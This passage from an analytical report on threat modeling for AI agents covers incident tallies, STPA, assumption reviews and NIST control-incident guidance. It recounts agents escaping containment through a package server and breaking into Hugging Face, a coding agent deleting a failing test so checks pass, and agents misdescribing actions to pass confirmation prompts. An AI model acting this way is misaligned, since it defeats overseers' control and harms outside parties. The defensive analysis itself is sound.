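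The results in the operator columns are worse. Only the developer of Grok clearly had a description of the specific problem, and it came from an outside researcher. Two other cases count in part, and four are unknown. Depending on what the unknown documents contain, between three and seven of the eight operators had a description of the threat, at least in part.

None of the eight had a control that prevented the incident, as must be true in any sample of incidents. UK AISI had no purpose-built system for monitoring its test in real time, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

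### Missing incidents and moving lists

Successful prevention can make a good threat list look bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company faces 120 potential incidents in a year and its list covers 100 of them, or 83%. If the company ignores the list and all 120 incidents occur, the fit is 83%. If its controls stop 80 of the listed incidents and none of the unlisted ones, 20 of each kind occur, and an outsider who compares the list with those incidents will find a fit of only 50%.

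The experts surveyed for OWASP ranked prompt injection first among risks to language-model applications, but it ranked twelfth in Lambros and Wilson's incident data. Lambros and Wilson suggest that fewer successful attacks may become public because developers actively defend against them. That is plausible, but the incident ranking is also very uncertain, with a range from fourth to eighteenth place.

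Unreported incidents probably raise the score, at least for lists that concentrate on attacks. Security researchers publish flaws as part of their job, while companies tend to keep accidents private. Kumar and colleagues found 336 records in which a generative AI agent had acted. One independent research website supplied 75 of them, and none of those 75 involved actual harm. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. We don't know whether the effect of unreported accidents is larger than the opposite effect of prevention.

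Incidents that become public often lack the details needed to classify them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that most reporting relies on public information, which leaves out the agent's reasoning and browser history. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts, finds no standard for reporting security incidents that involve agents. Published accounts can also be wrong. Wang, Alam and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 records after checking better sources, usually to fix a number, a date or a model's name. Two other records contradicted their sources. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

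Finally, the lists change in response to incidents. OWASP added a supply-chain threat, T17, five months after the Amazon Q attack. Scoring the attack against the current list would count it as a match, although the earlier list narrowly missed it. OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications gives incident data a quarter of the weight in its ranking. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes a similar change in OWASP's report on agent governance, which listed plausible threats in 2025 and actual flaws and breaches a year later.

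Contributors also use hindsight when they label older incidents. One of the cryptocurrency incidents that ppcvote proposed for OWASP's tracker happened in November 2024. ppcvote labeled it "agent goal hijack" and "human-agent trust exploitation", two categories from a list that OWASP published 13 months after the incident.

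## What would make threat models miss less?

The eight incidents in the tally exposed weak controls more than threats missing from the lists, so longer general lists would help little. Changing what operators write about their own systems, or what they do with it afterwards, is more promising.

### Does threat modeling change practice?

The best field evidence comes from New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. In 2017, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modeling to 25 of its staff, 37% of the workforce (*The Battle for New York*). None of the 25 had applied a threat-modeling method before.

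They learned a method called Center of Gravity, which began as a military idea. Each participant named the asset the rest of their job depended on, such as a firewall, and listed what it needed to work. They then listed the attacks and accidents that could stop each of those things from working, and planned defenses. The training was a one-hour class and a one-hour individual session, in which participants took an average of 37 minutes to produce a plan.

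The plans contained 147 defensive measures. Participants considered 33% of them new and 31% improvements on existing defenses, and thought the rest were already in place. After 30 days, 21 participants said they had carried out at least one measure, and 20 were using the method's ideas regularly. The researchers checked the results of three new controls after 120 days.

| New control | Result |
|---|---|
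| A second login step for 80 accounts | Blocked attempts to take over five privileged accounts |
| Monitoring software on 1,331 machines | Detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical |
| A 24-hour trial of a bug bounty program | Outsiders found three unknown flaws in a public web server |

Stevens and colleagues had no comparison group, and the participants were volunteers. A consultant might also have recommended a second login step without threat modeling. But the organization already followed the relevant security standards and still lacked these controls, so the exercise at least prompted people to add them.

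The follow-up may have mattered as much as the analysis. Within a week, six participants had put up a board of urgent priorities on a meeting-room wall, and the organization worked through them in two-week periods. Most of the Dutch practitioners interviewed in 2024 followed up less systematically. The New York study is good evidence that threat modeling can lead to action, but it doesn't show how many threats the participants missed.

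The training took 50 hours of staff time in total, plus the instructor's time. Installing and running the new controls presumably cost much more.

### Publishing the document

A team can overlook a threat because everyone on it shares the same assumption. Kohnfelder and Shostack want companies to publish their threat models partly so that customers and researchers can point out such gaps. OAuth's 2013 threat model, for example, was public, so Fett and colleagues could build its recommendations into their analysis and show that some attacks still succeeded.

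One objection to publishing threat models is that they help attackers plan. Kohnfelder and Shostack reply that a published threat model should describe how a product is protected, and that a passage too dangerous to publish probably describes a flaw the company should fix. They also point out that secrecy did not protect Iran's Natanz nuclear facility from the Stuxnet attack. Stuxnet came from a very determined attacker, though, so secrecy may still help against ordinary criminals.

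The reply is also weaker for AI agents, because developers can't yet fix some flaws, including prompt injection. A company can reasonably disclose that injection sometimes succeeds and withhold the wording that gets past its filter.

Agents can read published documents too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had used the ExploitGym paper to predict how they would be scored. A detailed public description of a company's monitors could help a misaligned agent avoid them. A company could let outsiders review such details in confidence, as Anthropic let METR review its risk report.

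A company that isn't ready to publish its threat model could still make it checkable later by posting a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits a word. If the company released the document after an incident, anyone could use the hash to confirm that it was the old version. The company would have to post one hash per version and say which version was in force. Otherwise, it could prepare several documents and release the most flattering one. Until the company releases the document, the hash doesn't help anyone find missing threats.

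Kohnfelder and Shostack expect that a company with a good threat model could publish it with little work. Staff would remove names, internal links and trade secrets, restore any context lost in doing so, and have someone review the result. Kohnfelder and Shostack argue for publishing threat models and leave testing the benefits to future work.

### Hazard analysis without an attacker

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method developed at MIT. The analyst starts from a loss and doesn't need to imagine an adversary. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes STPA's four steps, which we can apply to the coding agent that deletes a failing test.

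First, the analyst names the losses to avoid and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. Here, the loss is that faulty software reaches customers, and the hazard is that the tests pass although the code is broken.

Second, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. The developer instructs the agent and approves its work. The agent edits the repository and runs the tests. The test results go back to both the developer and the agent.

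Third, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists six ways, which the table applies to the action "change a test".

| How the action could go wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | The agent leaves an outdated test that accepts the bug |
| Incorrect | The agent deletes a test that was right to fail |
| Mistimed | The agent updates a test before anyone has agreed to change the requirement |
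| Wrong sequence | The agent pushes the code first and corrects the test afterwards |
| Prolonged | The agent keeps loosening a test until it accepts anything |
| Stopped early | The agent turns a test off temporarily, and the session ends before it turns it back on |

Fourth, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could happen and cause the loss. The agent might delete the test because it mistook the test for an obsolete one, because it followed an instruction in the README, or because the developer asked only for the tests to pass. The developer might then approve the change because the report shows no failures.

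That last scenario is the most useful, because a deleted test can't fail. The test program accurately reports that all remaining tests passed, and the developer doesn't misread the report. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that a loss can occur even when every component in the control loop works properly.

The analyst can now write a constraint that nobody may remove a test from the set that new code must pass unless a person separately approves the removal. To enforce it, the company could run the tests from a copy the agent can't edit and list any missing tests in the report. This would work whether the agent was mistaken, hijacked or misaligned.

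An analyst using STRIDE could anticipate the deleted test only after deciding to treat the agent as an outsider. STPA leads to this failure more directly, because changing files is one of the agent's control actions. But the analyst still has to think of the loss, and someone who listed only stolen data and deleted databases might never examine the tests.

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI agents. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose using it to identify hazards in an agent's work and derive safety requirements, then turning those requirements into software-enforceable rules on data flows and sequences of tool calls. For the coding agent, such a rule might block outbound connections once a session has read a credential. One of the researchers' aims is to rely less on users confirming each action.

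*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool in which a language model helps with hazard analysis. The hazards it finds include a report emailed before validation errors are resolved and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. A company that has an AI model write its threat model should probably treat that model as part of the system.

These papers show that analysts can use STPA on agents. Nobody appears to have measured what share of an agent's real threats STPA finds. The classroom experiments on recall tested STRIDE instead.

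STPA also takes a lot of work. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 loss scenarios. At five minutes each, reviewing just the scenarios would take about 27 hours. An agent with a shell can issue an almost unlimited number of commands, so the analyst has to group them, and a poor grouping can hide a threat.

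### Assumptions with a trigger for review

UK AISI's decision to accept open internet access in its tests went out of date as models improved, even though the network hadn't changed. Companies can guard against this by writing beside each assumption the event that should make someone check it again.

| Assumption about the coding agent | Check again when | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The package server can't pass traffic to other sites | A new model is better at finding software flaws | Every address the shell can reach through the server |
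| The credential opens only one repository | Anyone adds a tool or changes a credential | All credentials on the laptop, including old ones |
| A person reads every change | The agent starts producing many more changes | Whether reviewers notice a planted error |
| Sessions can't affect each other | The company starts running several agents at once | Shared servers, files and credentials |

A more capable model is the review trigger that ordinary software teams are least likely to have. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to frontier AI and derives the constraint that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. This is hard to satisfy because developers often learn what a model can do only after giving it access. They could at least withhold the old model's permissions from a new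 one until someone has reviewed the threat model's assumptions.

The trigger for reviewing a threat model should be hard to ignore. A note to "review after major model updates" relies on somebody remembering it. It would be safer if the company's software blocked any switch to a new AI model until a named person had reconfirmed each assumption in the threat model.

Reviewing a threat model's assumptions after each change to the agent seems to take little time. The 96 threat models that Van Landuyt and Joosen studied contained about seven written assumptions each. If a company changes its agent's model or tools every month and spends 15 minutes reviewing each assumption, the reviews take 7 × 12 × 0.25 = 21 hours a year. A thorough list for an agent would be longer, and some checks would take much more than 15 minutes.

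The evidence for assumption reviews is weak because it comes from failures that followed a missing or late review. UK AISI, for example, might have reconsidered internet access in June and reached the same decision.

### Attacking the assumptions continuously

People can also renew an assumption without noticing that it has become false. OpenAI's August report argues that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, because production systems change quickly. A gap may come from one person's mistake, or from several unrelated, individually harmless changes over days or weeks. The report recommends having AI agents continually try to break the most important guarantees.

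OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to do this in its research environment. In August it was still developing fully autonomous testing and carrying out the first assessments through its existing security processes. It is also adding decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them, and automatic probes that check whether its controls still work.

A smaller company could start with a nightly script. The script would open a throwaway session on the coding agent's laptop, try to contact an unapproved server, try the credential on a second repository, and submit a change without a required test. If any attempt succeeded, the script would alert someone to fix the control and reopen the threat model.

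More frequent tests catch gaps sooner. If a gap opens at a random time and the next test catches it, it stays open for half the testing interval on average, or about 15 days with monthly tests and 12 hours with nightly ones. OpenAI's agents got out again within about a day of the restart in July, so monthly tests would have been almost useless there.

A script can only check guarantees that someone has already written down. An AI agent that chooses its own attacks might find a route nobody had listed, which makes it more valuable but also more dangerous. UK AISI's agents were also working on a hacking exercise when they attacked real people. So the company has to pay for containment, computing time and staff to fix what the test agent finds. OpenAI's report describes a plan, not results. Even good results would need careful interpretation because, as with prompt injection, a stronger attacker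 might soon do better.

### Comparing each incident with the earlier document

After an incident, investigators could find the last threat model written before it and record whether the threat was named, described or acted on, and which assumption failed. If companies published these comparisons, outsiders could start to measure how often threat models anticipate failures, instead of matching news stories with general lists of threats.

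Some companies could already do this privately. In *Measuring the ROI of threat modeling*, Price suggests looking back 12 to 18 months after a launch to see whether the parts of a product that were threat modeled had fewer bug bounty findings than the parts that were not. Price also suggests checking what share of critical incidents occurred in parts that nobody had modeled, and gives 95% as an example of a powerful correlation.

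Whether 95% is impressive depends on how much of the product the company had modeled. If it had modeled only 5% of the parts, we would expect 95% even if threat modeling made no difference. If it had modeled half, critical incidents would be 19 times as common in the unmodeled parts as in the modeled ones. Even then, threat modeling may not be the cause, because careful teams may both model more threats and write better code. Companies may also model their riskiest parts first, which would make threat modeling look less effective than it is. Price is an executive at Shostack's threat-modeling consultancy and has an interest in showing that threat modeling works.

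Price also recommends counting the threats that teams found and fixed before release, which incident records omit. This would only partly correct for the omission because, as Price acknowledges, nobody can be sure that a fixed flaw would ever have caused harm.

The comparison should take only a few hours if the company has kept old versions of its threat model. Publishing it is harder, because the company may seem to have ignored a warning if the threat model included the failure, or to have been careless if it didn't. Lawyers may therefore advise against publication. UK AISI did publicly acknowledge what it had failed to anticipate, but it is a government institute with no product to sell.

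Publishing scores could also encourage vague threat models, so investigators should give little credit for entries too broad to act on.

### What does the NIST guidance require?

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, the US government's guidance on agents that act outside their instructions. All ten of its practices are voluntary. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say it may also apply to organizations that deploy such agents.

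The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits on its task or undermine human oversight. They count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, so injection can't be the primary cause of a control incident. Their definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in but exclude EchoLeak. They also define near-misses, which many organizations might otherwise never record.

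The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Several match what went wrong in July:

- Give agents only the access they need, and where possible use computing environments that are discarded after a single run.
- Restrict communication between agents to intended channels.
- Design security controls on the expectation that agents will often find and exploit flaws and misconfigurations.
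- Verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work.
- Coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

The third item builds into the design an assumption that earlier threat models for agents often lacked. The fourth is close to the rule OpenAI needed when it resumed its tests on 7 July. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend that organizations use AI agents to attack their own controls only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems, which would limit some of the continuous testing described above.

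In early December, Parnes (2026) objected in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do advise operators to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents, but operators are free to ignore the advice, so a company in Hugging Face's position can't insist on it.

Writing severity criteria takes little work, but discarding the environment after every run and routing all network access through a monitored gateway would slow down research.

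### Predicting causes or limiting damage?

All these remedies take time that a company could spend on reducing the harm from failures it didn't foresee. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) assumes that "incidents are inevitable" and recommends strengthening detection and containment as well as prevention. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports a similar emphasis in advice for US government agencies and critical infrastructure facing attacks that use AI.

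Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coding agent faces 20 threats. Each has a 5% chance of occurring in a year and would cost $100,000, so the expected loss is $100,000 a year. A team that finds and blocks eight of them, a recall of 40%, reduces the loss to $60,000. The team could then reduce it to $30,000 either by finding and blocking six more, which would raise recall to 70%, or by halving the cost of every incident that still occurs, including those that nobody predicted.

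Halving the damage from missed threats may be easier than finding many more of them. Most of the student teams that analyzed the publishing system had a recall below 40%, and nobody knows a reliable way to reach 70% on a new kind of system. A recent backup limits the damage whether an attacker, a user or an agent deletes the data.

However, some damage, such as a data leak, is hard to limit once it starts. The harm may also fall on outsiders, as it did at Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI could not back up or restore. In such cases, the operator has to limit in advance what the agent can reach.

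Setting those limits also takes some prediction. OpenAI's block on direct internet access failed because the company misjudged what an agent could reach through the package server. An analyst still has to work out what an agent can reach, which losses matter and which of those can be reversed. Knowing why the agent might cause them is less important.

Limits have drawbacks, since an agent with less access can do less. Japan AISI also warns that an operator who can't tell how far an incident has spread may have to shut down far more than necessary. That is a reason to keep good logs and build a way to stop one agent without stopping them all.

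Causes still matter when they affect how likely a loss is or whether a control will work. PocketOS would have had reason to protect its database sooner if it had considered an overeager agent as well as a thief. A confirmation prompt may catch an honest mistake, but it gives little protection against an agent that misdescribes what it is about to do.
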